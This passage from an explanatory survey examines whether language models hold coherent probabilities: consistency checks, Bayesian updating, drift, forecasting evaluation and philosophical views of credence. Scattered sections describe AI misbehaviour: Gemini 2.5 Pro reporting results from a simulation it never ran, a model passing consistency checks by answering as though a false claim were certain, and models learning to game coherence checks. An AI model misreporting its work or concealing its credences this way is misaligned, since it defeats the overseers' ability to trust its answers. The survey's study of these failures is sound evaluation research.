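Some of the ordering failures are also debatable, because Freedman and Toni counted ties as failures, whereas Paleka and colleagues' consequence check allows them. A model that answers in multiples of five may well give 60% to both a claim and a slightly narrower one. When Freedman and Toni replaced the stated number with an average of the five most likely numbers, weighted by their token probabilities, GPT-4o's failure rate on more specific claims fell from 34% to 24%, while its failure rate on negation stayed near 58%. This suggests that rounding caused many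 of the ordering failures but few of the negation failures. Freedman and Toni tested GPT-4o on only 100 claims, and none of the seven models is newer than 2024.

### Updating on evidence

A model can also have coherent probabilities and revise them badly when it learns something. Bayes' rule says how much to revise them. The odds between two hypotheses should change by a factor equal to how much more probable the evidence is under one than under the other:

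$$\frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)}\times\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}$$

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov et al., 2025) measured how closely models follow this rule. In one example, a speaker is about to name a favourite author. Suppose a model gives "Jane Austen" a probability of 0.02 and "William Shakespeare" 0.06, so the odds are 1 to 3. Suppose it also gives the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" three times as much probability coming from an Austen fan as from a Shakespeare fan. After reading that sentence, the model should give the two authors equal probability, so the expected change in log odds is ln 3, or 1.10. If the odds only rise to 1 to 2, the observed change is ln 1.5, or 0.41.

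The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed changes. It was calculated over 6,460 combinations, which paired authors with evidence and earlier conversation, and did the same for similar items in nine other categories. The coefficient ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. It had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of a model's number of parameters, which are the numbers it learns in training.

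A high coefficient does not mean that the changes are the right size, since a model that always moved its log odds by 40% of the proper amount would score a perfect 1. Imran and colleagues therefore also report the slope of observed against expected changes, which was below 1 for every model and 0.48 for the largest Qwen. At that slope, evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplies them by about 3. The models may update more than this suggests, because noise in the measured probability of the evidence also lowers the slope.

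These results all come from models trained to predict text, with no later training as assistants, and none had more than about 14 billion parameters. The coefficient also relies on token probabilities, which depend heavily on the surrounding text. Extending the trend to current models on this evidence alone would be risky.

Results with assistants were mixed. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues found that models broadly followed Bayes' rule when they saw flips of a biased coin, and that most of their errors came from poor starting probabilities. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that two models came close to the ideal update in a scenario about doctors and nurses. But their answers changed substantially with the order in which the researchers asked for the probabilities. The order would make no difference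 to someone with settled, coherent credences.

Filbry and colleagues tested newer models on longer series of evidence. In a game of Twenty Questions, a model asked yes-or-no questions to identify an animal and, after each answer, rated how well each candidate fitted everything it had learned. The researchers compared these ratings with the results of applying Bayes' rule to the model's own probabilities for the individual answers. In a second task, ProteinWorld, the model had to identify one of eight invented protein classes from up to six experiments. The prompt stated the starting probabilities and the exact chances of each result, so the correct answer did not depend on the model's opinions.

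They measured each error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *p* is the correct distribution and *q* is the model's, this is

$$\sum_{\theta}p(\theta)\ln\frac{p(\theta)}{q(\theta)}$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the correct probabilities and a model's is zero when the two agree and especially high when the model gives a very low probability to something that is still possible. If the correct probabilities of two classes are 0.80 and 0.20, the divergence is 0.19 nats for a model that gives each class 0.50, and 0.43 nats for a model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01.

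Without reasoning, all five open models, including three from 2026, made large errors after a few pieces of evidence. By the end, they gave the right answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian that chose its own questions. The newer models often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability.

With reasoning switched on, the three newer models were almost exactly right on ProteinWorld, and their occasional errors were arithmetic slips. In Twenty Questions, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent with its own probabilities for up to ten questions. This result is weaker, but it is better evidence of whether a model's own opinions are consistent, because a model can pass ProteinWorld by applying a formula to numbers in the prompt.

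A harder version of ProteinWorld had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified that the problem needed a simulation, but reported results from one it had not run. Once it could execute Python code, it ran a simulation and came close to the correct probabilities.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, found that replacing a model's intuitive revisions with an exact calculation does not always improve its results. They tried several ways of having models revise their probabilities and measured each method's deviation from a Bayesian update, which they call the information processing gap. Some methods were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb and often did better on the tasks themselves. They infer that the models' probabilities for the evidence were wrong, so exact calculations from them were wrong too.

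A hypothetical case shows how this can happen. A model gives a patient a 0.20 probability of being ill, then is told that the patient has three symptoms, each of which it estimates to be four times as likely in ill patients as in healthy ones. If it treats the symptoms as independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 64 and raises the probability to 0.94. But if the symptoms nearly always occur together, the three together might be only six times as likely in ill patients, which would make the correct probability 0.60. A model that intuitively answered somewhat below 0.94 would then be more accurate than one that calculated the answer from its own estimates. On ProteinWorld, the prompt supplied the correct numbers, so exact calculation could only help.

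### Drift without new evidence

Someone with coherent beliefs can't expect to become more confident in a particular answer. If she did, she should already be more confident. Yamin and colleagues relied on the same law when they withheld a fact about a patient. Applied to a sequence of beliefs, it is known as the martingale property:

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_{n+1}\mid A_1,\dots,A_n]=\theta_n$$

Here $A_1,\dots,A_n$ are the answers so far and $\theta_n$ is the set of probabilities for the next one. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.60 and answer B 0.40, then writes one answer drawn at random from those probabilities. Its probability for A might rise to 0.70 if it wrote A and fall to 0.45 if it wrote B. The average is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.60, so the property holds. If the probability for A instead stayed at 0.60 after the model wrote B, the average would be 0.66, and the model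 would be drifting towards A without learning anything about the question.

*Are Large Language Models Bayesian?* applied this test to language models and found violations in three experiments with artificial tasks, such as generating random numbers. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used ordinary multiple-choice questions instead. They told a model to answer the same question repeatedly, one letter per line, and recorded its token probabilities at each step. The probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B drifted for about the first five answers and then stabilized.

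Kim and colleagues take this to mean that the model has a coherent true belief that it can't reach immediately, but the accuracy of the answers counts against that. On a set of common-sense questions, the distribution from long sequences of answers was right 50% of the time, compared with 78% when the researchers asked each question once. On two other sets it was 15 to 18 points worse. The prompt included a sample sequence of mixed letters to show the format, so the model may have been writing a plausible-looking list instead of reporting its beliefs.

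Starting the list with five answers the model had given to the plain question fixed most of this, reducing the drift and bringing accuracy back to 78%. The researchers also trained models to make their early probabilities match their later ones, which cut the drift sharply in Llama and OLMo 3 7B and left Llama's accuracy about the same. They stress that a lack of drift doesn't guarantee good probabilities, since a model that always gave every option the same probability would never drift. Both models are small, and the experiment doesn't directly show whether a frontier model drifts.

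### Scale, reasoning and averaging

Larger models are generally more consistent, but the improvement is uneven. GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5 on three of Fluri and colleagues' checks, but on Bayes' rule it had 30 strong violations to GPT-3.5's 35. Zhu and Griffiths found smaller deviations in the larger model of each family, but Freedman and Toni found that GPT-4o failed the negation check slightly more often than GPT-4o mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro is much more capable than any of these models, and it was still vulnerable to Dutch books in separate conversations.

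Reasoning helps a great deal when the model can see everything it needs, as in the protein experiments, but much less when it has to agree with answers it can't see. In Freedman and Toni's tests, telling models to think step by step left average failure rates almost unchanged. For negation, the rate was 73% with the instruction and 72% without it, though most of those models were small. Reasoning can even make a model's answers differ more between conversations, as it did in Smolin and Wilder's experiment with replayed passages.

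Fluri and colleagues tried to get around this by instructing GPT-4 to write out the opposite question first and then answer both. Strong violations of negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on paraphrases and from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' rule. The instruction made the model more consistent with the one related question it had put into the conversation, but not more consistent in general. The samples are too small to prove that it made the other two kinds of violation more common.

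Averaging repeated answers removes random variation but not systematic error. Randomness explained few of the strong paraphrase violations that Fluri and colleagues found, and Freedman and Toni's models often failed even after averaging. If systematic error shifts a model's answers from 0.10 to 0.18 on average, averaging a thousand of them will only give a more precise estimate of 0.18. Averaging over different presentations of the same evidence may help more. *LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization* (2025) reports that models of this type systematically violate the martingale property but still make nearly optimal predictions overall. Filbry and colleagues summarise this as being Bayesian only on average over the order of the evidence.

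Filbry and colleagues recommend keeping an explicit record of an AI system's probabilities when it does scientific research over many sessions, and carrying that record from one conversation to the next. Each new conversation would then start from the recorded probabilities, which people could also inspect. Filbry and colleagues leave building a system that does this to future work.

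## Can consistency checks evaluate a model whose answers nobody can verify?

The simplest way to evaluate a forecaster is to wait until the outcomes are known and then score the forecasts. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* with language models' forecasts on 1,367 events from prediction markets. Nobody can score a forecast about 2050 this way yet, and people may never be able to grade the judgement of a system that knows more than any human expert. Fluri and colleagues proposed consistency checks for these cases, arguing that people who can't tell whether an answer is correct can often still tell that two answers can't both be correct.

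### What a violation proves

To run a consistency check, a person only has to verify how the questions are related, which is usually much easier than answering them. Nobody knows how many women will sit in the US Senate in 2035, but exactly one of "more than half" and "half or fewer" will be true. If a model gives each a probability of 0.6, the two sum to 1.2 instead of 1, so at least one is off by 0.1 or more. The check doesn't show which one, and both could be off by much more.

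No single outcome can refute a forecast of 0.6, so "wrong" here means that no coherent set of probabilities contains both forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar's measure extends this reasoning to any number of questions. If a set of forecasts scores 0.08, at least one of them must differ from the correct probability by 0.08 or more.

The arbitrage metric instead guarantees that the trader's profit equals the improvement in the forecasts' total logarithmic score from correcting them. Each forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. For example, replacing forecasts of 0.50 for an event and 0.60 for its negation with the corrected 0.45 and 0.55 improves their combined score by 0.01, whether or not the event happens.

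A single violation shows that a model has made an error, but a model can pass every check and still be wrong about everything. Fluri and colleagues mostly used rules that always hold, so that every violation would be a real mistake, and accepted that they would find fewer mistakes as a result.

The method works on questions that nobody can yet answer. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B to forecast a stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead. The model's incoherence was between three and four times as high as when it forecast the next day's return.

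### Chess engines and legal decisions

Chess was a natural first test because engines are far better at it than people. Even a strong player often can't tell whether an engine has evaluated a position correctly, though anyone can see who wins a game. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that scores each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). They looked for pairs of positions that should have the same score.

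If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board should not change the evaluation. Swapping the two sides' pieces should not change it either, if the player to move is swapped too. When a player has only one legal move, making it should leave the evaluation unchanged. The same is nearly true of the engine's recommended move, because its evaluation is meant to estimate the result of best play. The table shows how often the scores before and after these changes differed by more than a given amount.

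| Check | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board rotated or reflected | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move played | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move played | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Sides swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The engine was consistent most of the time, but it made a very large error in 0.09% of the 200,000 positions, or about 180. The figures for rotated boards are probably higher than they would be in ordinary play, because the researchers generated those positions artificially and recorded the largest difference across seven transformations. Some failures also occur in real games. In one position from a master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, which let White force checkmate, its estimate for Black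 fell to zero.

Letting the engine search eight times as many positions before each evaluation cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6 but did not eliminate them.

Rare errors are hard to find by random sampling. A tester needs about 3,300 random positions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of an error that affects 0.09% of positions, and about 33,000 if the error is ten times as rare. Fluri and colleagues therefore also used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the positions with the largest inconsistencies and varies them to look for worse ones. They ran it three times on a version of the engine with more search than the one in the table above.

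| Difference after rotating or reflecting | Random search | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.5–8.9% |
| More than 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.9–1.2% |
| More than 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2–0.5% |
| More than 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.08–0.2% |

The algorithm found fewer small discrepancies than random search, but many more large ones. Fluri and colleagues report an improvement of up to nine times, and the most successful run exceeded that. They expect stronger models may have errors so rare that only a targeted search can find them, and say it is unclear whether any search can find the important ones efficiently.

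The researchers also tested legal decisions, where the correct answer may be unknowable for other reasons. If a court keeps a suspect in jail, for example, nobody learns whether that person would have reoffended. They gave GPT-3.5 the criminal records of 1,560 real suspects and asked whether to grant bail, then made each record better or worse and asked again. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one.

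This check depends on a principle of fairness, that more crimes should not help a suspect, rather than on a law of logic. Few people would reject the principle, but similar checks on less extreme cases would be easier to dispute.

In another legal experiment, a classifier predicted whether cases before the European Court of Human Rights involved a violation. When the researchers reworded a randomly chosen fact, the prediction changed only if it was already close to 50%. When they reworded the fact the classifier weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions changed. Finding that fact required access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack.

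### Does consistency indicate accuracy?

Leela Chess Zero can beat any human and still contradict itself, so individual violations say little about how good a model is overall. Average consistency might be more informative. If the correct probability of an event is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected Brier score is

$$p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

The first part is the same for every forecaster. Incoherent forecasts can't all equal the correct probabilities, so incoherence always adds something to the second part. But coherence doesn't guarantee that the second part is small, because coherent forecasts can all be wrong.

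Paleka and colleagues measured the relationship between consistency and accuracy on two sets of questions whose answers they knew. The table gives the correlation, across forecasters, between the average arbitrage metric on each check and the Brier score. A positive number means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
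|---|---|---|
| Cond | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| CondCond | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| AndOr | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

General ability explains part of this correlation, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. For comparison, the correlation between forecasters' Brier scores and their error rates on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was 0.55 on the first set and 0.38 on the second. The conditional check, Cond, predicted accuracy considerably better than MMLU did.

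These correlations are very uncertain. Paleka and colleagues had 15 forecasters, built from only eight models, and left out any that did worse than guessing 50% every time. Even with 14 independent forecasters, a correlation of 0.60 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.86, and a correlation of −0.36 with a true value from about −0.75 to 0.2. The researchers also compared ten checks, so the highest correlations are probably too high. The result for the conditional check is more convincing than the others because its correlation was high on both sets.

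Some checks may be more informative than others because a weak forecaster can't pass them just by staying close to 0.5. The forecaster that answers 0.5 to everything passes seven of the ten checks, but fails Cond, CondCond and But. It fails the conditional check, Cond, badly. The product of two forecasts of 0.5 is 0.25, but its joint forecast is 0.5, which gives an arbitrage metric of about 0.07, seven times the cut-off for a failure. On the news questions, the three checks it fails also have the highest correlations. The pattern is less clear on the questions from forecasting sites, where But had a low correlation.

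The Brier scores may also be unreliable. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) examined how researchers test models on past events, including in the earlier work on consistency, and warned that questions written from news articles often give away their answers. On a similar set of questions from another group, even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time. Questions from forecasting sites can also give away their answers. If someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and the question was settled by 2025, the answer must have been no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

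Leaked answers could also produce a correlation between accuracy and consistency that would not hold for genuine forecasts, because a model that remembered how every event turned out would be both accurate and consistent.

Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger relationship in newer models. Across 15 models, the rankings by coherence and by accuracy, measured with the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.91. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence and only 32 in Brier score. Some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, since their training data ended after the period the questions covered.

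The type of question may also have strengthened the relationship. Next-day stock returns are close to unpredictable, so a model gains little from knowing more than the others. Most of the difference in the models' Brier scores probably comes from how well they turn the same price history into probabilities, and incoherence is a direct sign of doing that badly. The relationship could be weaker for questions about politics or science, where models differ more in what they know.

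### Which answers to distrust

All these correlations compare forecasters with each other, but someone who already relies on a model would rather know which of its answers to distrust. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether consistency checks can identify those answers. He used seven current models and mostly invented situations whose correct probabilities he could calculate.

In one example, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model sees how often each source has been right before. The model gives the probability that the plant will close. In separate conversations, it also gives the probability that one of the sources, a newspaper, is careful, and the probability of closure if the newspaper is careful and if it is careless. The correct numbers fit together through the law of total probability:

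$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307$$

Potash compared each model's direct answer with the indirect answer calculated from its other probabilities, and measured the gap in log odds. In all seven models, direct answers with larger gaps tended to have larger errors (rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62). The table gives the average error, also in log odds, for the five models that had more than a few large gaps. Near 50%, an error of 0.4 is about 10 percentage points.

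| | Error when the gap is at most 0.1 | Error when the gap is over 0.5 | Indirect answer closer to the truth when the gap is over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.41 | 1.68 | 64% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.24 | 1.15 | 50% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.29 | 0.75 | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 28% |

Part of this relationship is automatic, because if two answers to the same question are 0.5 apart, at least one must be at least 0.25 from the truth. The gap is still a useful warning, since anyone can calculate it without knowing the truth. But users can't tell from the gap which answer to keep. The indirect answer was usually better for Gemini and usually worse for Haiku.

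Asking a question in several wordings and averaging the answers helps with some models but not others. Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly changed direction with the wording, so averaging would reduce them. Gemini's gaps tended to persist across all three wordings.

A small gap is much weaker evidence. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most coherent model. Its direct and indirect answers were only 0.08 apart on average, but its direct answers were 0.34 from the truth. Some of that error comes from items that describe chances in words such as "usually", which a model can reasonably translate into different numbers from the ones Potash used. A check that only compares the model's answers with each other could not detect the error, whatever its cause.

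Nobody has yet tested these relationships on the questions where people most need them, because measuring accuracy requires known answers. Paleka and colleagues hope their results will extend to more capable forecasters and longer horizons. Their 900 questions about events up to 2028 will eventually provide one test.

### Correcting inconsistent forecasts

If consistency goes with accuracy, making a forecaster more consistent might make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a system called ArbitrageForecaster to try this. It is a program that corrects the answers of an ordinary language model, in their experiments GPT-4o mini. For the negation check, it works like this:

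1. The program receives a question and writes its negation.
2. It asks the language model for a probability for each, in separate queries. Suppose the answers are 0.50 for the event and 0.60 for its negation.
3. It calculates the corrected forecasts from the arbitrage metric, here 0.45 and 0.55.
4. It returns the corrected forecast for the original question, 0.45.

This doesn't automatically make the new forecasts consistent, because the program uses different related questions each time. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The program corrects the first answer with the second and gets 0.55, then corrects the second with the third and gets 0.65. The two corrected forecasts still differ by 0.1, just as the original ones did.

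Applying the program to its own output can reduce the remaining violations. Paleka and colleagues prove that the violations shrink to zero if the related questions are always the same and the repeated corrections settle on a value between 0 and 1. But the cost grows very fast. Using all ten checks takes 49 queries for each question, and four levels of correction would cost about $2,500 per question even with a cheap model, so the researchers tried only a few combinations. The table shows the average arbitrage metric on the news questions before any correction and after four rounds.

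| Check used for correction | Violations of that check | Violations of Cond | All ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each correction greatly reduced violations of the check it targeted. Correcting for negation made the forecasts less accurate and more than doubled their violations of the conditional check. When the researchers corrected for both negation and paraphrase, violations of both checks almost disappeared, but the Brier score rose to 0.202.

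It may seem odd that accuracy can fall when the corrected forecasts are guaranteed a better combined score. The guarantee covers the question and its negation together, and ArbitrageForecaster reports only one of them. If the event in the example happens, lowering its forecast from 0.50 to 0.45 was a mistake, even though lowering the forecast for the negation from 0.60 to 0.55 more than made up for it. If GPT-4o mini is worse at judging negated questions, the correction mixes poor forecasts into better ones. (The guarantee also applies to the logarithmic score and not to the Brier score.)

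The same weakness could explain the damage to the conditional check. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.30 and its negation 0.70, which is coherent. It gives 0.10 to that event and a second one both happening but, because the negated question is long and confusing, only 0.30 to their not both happening. The correction raises the joint forecast from 0.10 to 0.34, above the 0.30 forecast for the first event alone.

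Paleka and colleagues conclude that the corrections brought no reliable gains in accuracy or on other checks. That is fair for the experiments as a group, but the expected-evidence correction reduced average violations on all ten checks and improved the Brier score. It adds a new related question each time, so it may work mainly by averaging several partly independent estimates. The researchers suggest comparing it with a model that simply considers the related questions before answering.

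### Training for consistency

Developers can also train the model itself, either by rewarding coherent answers or by rewarding accurate forecasts and seeing whether coherence improves. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reports some success with the second approach. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak and colleagues rewarded a model for forecasting outcomes correctly, and its arbitrage violations fell although the training did not target them. This makes sense because perfectly accurate probabilities would also be coherent.

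Rewarding coherence directly is attractive because it doesn't require known outcomes, so developers could use questions about 2050. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using their measure as the reward, and Andrews proposes adding a penalty for incoherence during training. Paleka and colleagues imagine repeatedly training a model on the corrected output of its own ArbitrageForecaster. But they warn that a model could learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better.

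They propose choosing the checks at random for each question, or using an adversary that looks for checks the model is likely to fail. Both would make particular checks harder to exploit, but the underlying problem would remain. Andrews and Sarkar's measure detects every inconsistency in a set of forecasts, but they note that it gives a perfect score to a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. A reward for coherence alone therefore can't distinguish a good forecaster from a dogmatic one.

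Combining the two kinds of reward avoids this on questions whose outcomes become known. Potash describes a more ambitious plan, Scientist AI, from the research organisation LawZero. Its designers want to train a system whose probabilities approach the correct Bayesian answer, with an objective that also penalises inconsistent probabilities for competing explanations. The seven models Potash tested had no such training. Once a model has trained on a check, that check is no longer good evidence about the model, so evaluators need checks that developers have kept out of training.

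### Coherent answers based on a false assumption

A model can also be coherent while systematically misrepresenting its credences. It only has to choose a false claim *L* and answer every question as though *L* were certain:

$$P'(X) = P(X \mid L) = \frac{P(X \text{ and } L)}{P(L)}$$

The new probabilities *P′* obey the laws of probability, so they pass every check in the earlier table. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.2 to a chemical plant being safe, and assigns an accident this year a probability of 0.01 if the plant is safe and 0.30 if it isn't. Its overall credence in an accident is 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.30, or 0.242. If it answers as though the plant were certainly safe, it will give 0.01 for an accident, 0.99 for no accident and 1 for the plant being safe, and these answers are consistent with each other.

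Fluri and colleagues hope that consistency tests could help expose dishonest models, because they assume it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. That assumption is plausible for a model that makes up each false answer separately, particularly if it can't see what it said in other conversations. It is much less plausible if the model follows one simple rule, such as answering as though the plant were safe.

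A forecaster might adopt a false assumption without any intention to deceive. Paleka, Goel and colleagues describe a way to do well on a forecasting benchmark by gambling. Suppose someone forecasting US politics in 2025 from the standpoint of 2023 thinks the two parties are equally likely to win the presidency. A gambler picks a winner and makes every other forecast on that assumption. If the answers to all the questions follow from who wins, an honest forecaster who gives 0.5 to each has a Brier score of 0.25. The gambler scores either 0 or 1, and so has a 50% chance of beating every honest competitor. The gambler's forecasts are completely coherent, and half the time they also look extremely accurate.

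Testing forecasts on many unrelated events makes this strategy much less likely to succeed. A similar test can help with questions nobody can verify, if the answers have consequences that people can observe sooner. For example, a coherent model that says the plant is safe must also give low probabilities to leaks and failed inspections. Several leaks would then be evidence against the whole set of answers. But this test can't reveal a false assumption that has no observable consequences.

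### Forecasts that affect their own outcome

Consistency checks assume that asking a question does not change the answer. That assumption fails in the earlier example of the bank whose depositors react to a published forecast. Let *q* be the published probability that the bank will fail, and *f*(*q*) the actual probability of failure once people have read the forecast. The forecast is accurate only if it is a fixed point:

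$$q = f(q)$$

If depositors withdraw their money only when the published probability of failure is above 0.5, *f*(*q*) might be 0.9 for any forecast above 0.5 and 0.1 for any other. Both 0.1 and 0.9 are then fixed points, so two accurate forecasts can fail the negation check. A model that always chooses 0.9 for failure passes the check, but publishing its forecast leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the bank then probably fails.

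Fluri and colleagues consider this problem critical for superhuman models that advise on important decisions, partly because the checks can affect what happens. Suppose a model recommends a merger and forecasts that it will be profitable. If the directors run consistency checks and cancel the merger when the answers conflict, the company's future depends on the model's answers. An honest report of the model's current credence may then differ from the forecast that would prove accurate.

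A researcher can make the checks valid again by including the published forecast in the question. For example, they could suppose that the newspapers report a probability of 0.1, then ask in separate questions how likely the bank is to fail and how likely it is to survive. The two answers should sum to 1 because the public has read the same forecast in both cases. This tests whether the model's predictions about the depositors are coherent, but somebody still has to decide which forecast to publish.

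## Do coherent choices show that a model has credences?

Suppose a language model passed every test described so far, so that its probabilities for related questions were coherent and its bets and decisions followed from them. Philosophers would still disagree about whether it had credences, because they disagree about what a credence is.

On the behaviourist view, credences are whatever numbers represent an agent's preferences. If a woman's choices meet the conditions of a theorem like Savage's, her credences are just the probabilities the theorem derives from those choices, not a further fact about her mind. Keeling and Street note that this view is common in microeconomics. Its main attraction is that it gives the numbers a clear meaning. Nobody can feel the difference between a credence of 0.25 and one of 0.30, but they lead to different choices about a bet that costs 0.27 and pays 1.

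On the mentalist view, a credence is a real state inside the agent that, together with its utilities, causes its behaviour. The main argument for this view is that people use credences to explain behaviour. If a doctor orders a test because she is fairly confident that a patient is ill, her confidence must be more than a summary of the tests she orders. Mentalists don't have to restrict credences to brains. Keeling and Street explain that a computer could have them if credences are functional states, which are defined by their role in a system, and if computation can produce such states. Someone can accept this and still deny that a computer could have conscious experiences.

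*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* quotes an interpretationist definition from Goldstein and Lederman (2025), on which a system has certain beliefs and desires just when an observer can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and acts rationally. People attribute beliefs to one another in a similar way, without inspecting anyone's brain. Interpretationists can use anything a system does as evidence, including what it says, and its preferences don't have to satisfy a theorem's conditions exactly.

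Lederman and Mahowald (2024) note that interpretationism could explain how a language model can make up a new name for something. Nobody used the name for that thing in the training text, so its reference can't come from there, but it could come from the model's intentions, if the model has any. They add that the view allows very simple creatures to have beliefs, and differs sharply from views on which belief requires consciousness or intelligence. Critics may think this makes beliefs too easy to have.

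### Does fitting a theorem amount to having credences?

The philosopher Lyle Zynda (2000) objected that preferences that fit the usual theory also fit rival ones. Take the medical assistant with a credence of 0.40 that the patient is ill. Now describe its confidence on another scale, *b* = 9*p* + 1, which gives 1 to an impossibility and 10 to a certainty. Suppose that the assistant doesn't maximise expected utility but instead chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

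$$\sum_s b(s)\,U(a,s) - \sum_s U(a,s)$$

The assistant's confidence is 4.6 in "ill" and 6.4 in "healthy". With the patient's utilities, testing scores 4.6 × 60 + 6.4 × 90 − 150, or 702, and not testing scores 4.6 × 10 + 6.4 × 100 − 110, or 576. These scores are nine times the expected utilities of 78 and 64, so the assistant will always make the same choices as if it maximised expected utility. But its confidences break the laws of probability, because they add up to 11 on a scale where certainty is 10. We can't tell from the choices alone whether the assistant has probabilistic credences and maximises expected utility, or has these non-probabilistic confidences and follows the other rule.

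One reply is that the two descriptions are equivalent and differ only in their units, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. *Realism and representations in decision theory* discusses when two representations differ only in notation, and argues that without an answer it is unclear what probabilistic credences are. The reply seems right for this example. If researchers found a quantity inside a network that equalled 4.6 when the model acted on a probability of 0.40, they could convert it without losing information. The reply would also mean that the laws of probability partly reflect a choice of scale. Zynda's suggestions include taking credences less literally, or using something besides preferences, such as simplicity, to favour the probabilistic description.

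Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek (2007) asked whether an agent needs preferences to have credences. They imagined a Zen monk who has opinions about the mountains in front of him but is indifferent to everything that could happen. He seems to have credences, though no bet would reveal them. A behaviourist can answer that the monk would have preferences in other circumstances, but must then specify which ones, and coming to care about money might also change the monk's opinions. Language models may not care about payoffs either. If the monk has credences, a model's indifference to money doesn't show that it lacks them.

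Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that a representation can fit perfectly and still be false. For example, one can represent a bank machine as a human teller who never tires. Their other example is Sherlock Holmes, who maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and is confident that a certain course of action would do it, but he still prefers the course that keeps her safe. Because a representation theorem derives credences from preferences, it still assigns Holmes his old credences, which he no longer has.

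A behaviourist could say that this story is impossible, because credences are whatever fits the preferences. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this adds an assumption the theorem doesn't contain. If the assumption is empirical, the evidence is against it. People often act against what they know to be in their interest, and many would leave a room to avoid a cockroach they know is harmless. Beliefs are also connected to fear, memory and perception, so it would be surprising if preferences alone determined them. If the assumption isn't empirical, they consider the resulting view uninteresting. Treating the assumption as a definition protects it from refutation but can't show that the numbers are the degrees of belief people ordinarily talk about.

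Their argument refutes the inference from "this agent's choices fit some credences" to "this agent has those credences". It is less damaging to interpretationism, which can use more than an agent's preferences. For example, Holmes might say after his injury that he hopes Adler is in danger, and someone who treated a bank machine as a human teller would expect it to take holidays.

It also leaves the theorems useful for measurement. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, separates measuring degrees of belief from justifying claims about what rational beliefs are like, and argues that Ramsey was solving the problem of measurement. Bets can measure a model's credences if there is other evidence that it has some and acts on them, just as a thermometer can measure temperature if there is separate evidence that heat expands the liquid inside it.

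### Do researchers mean it literally?

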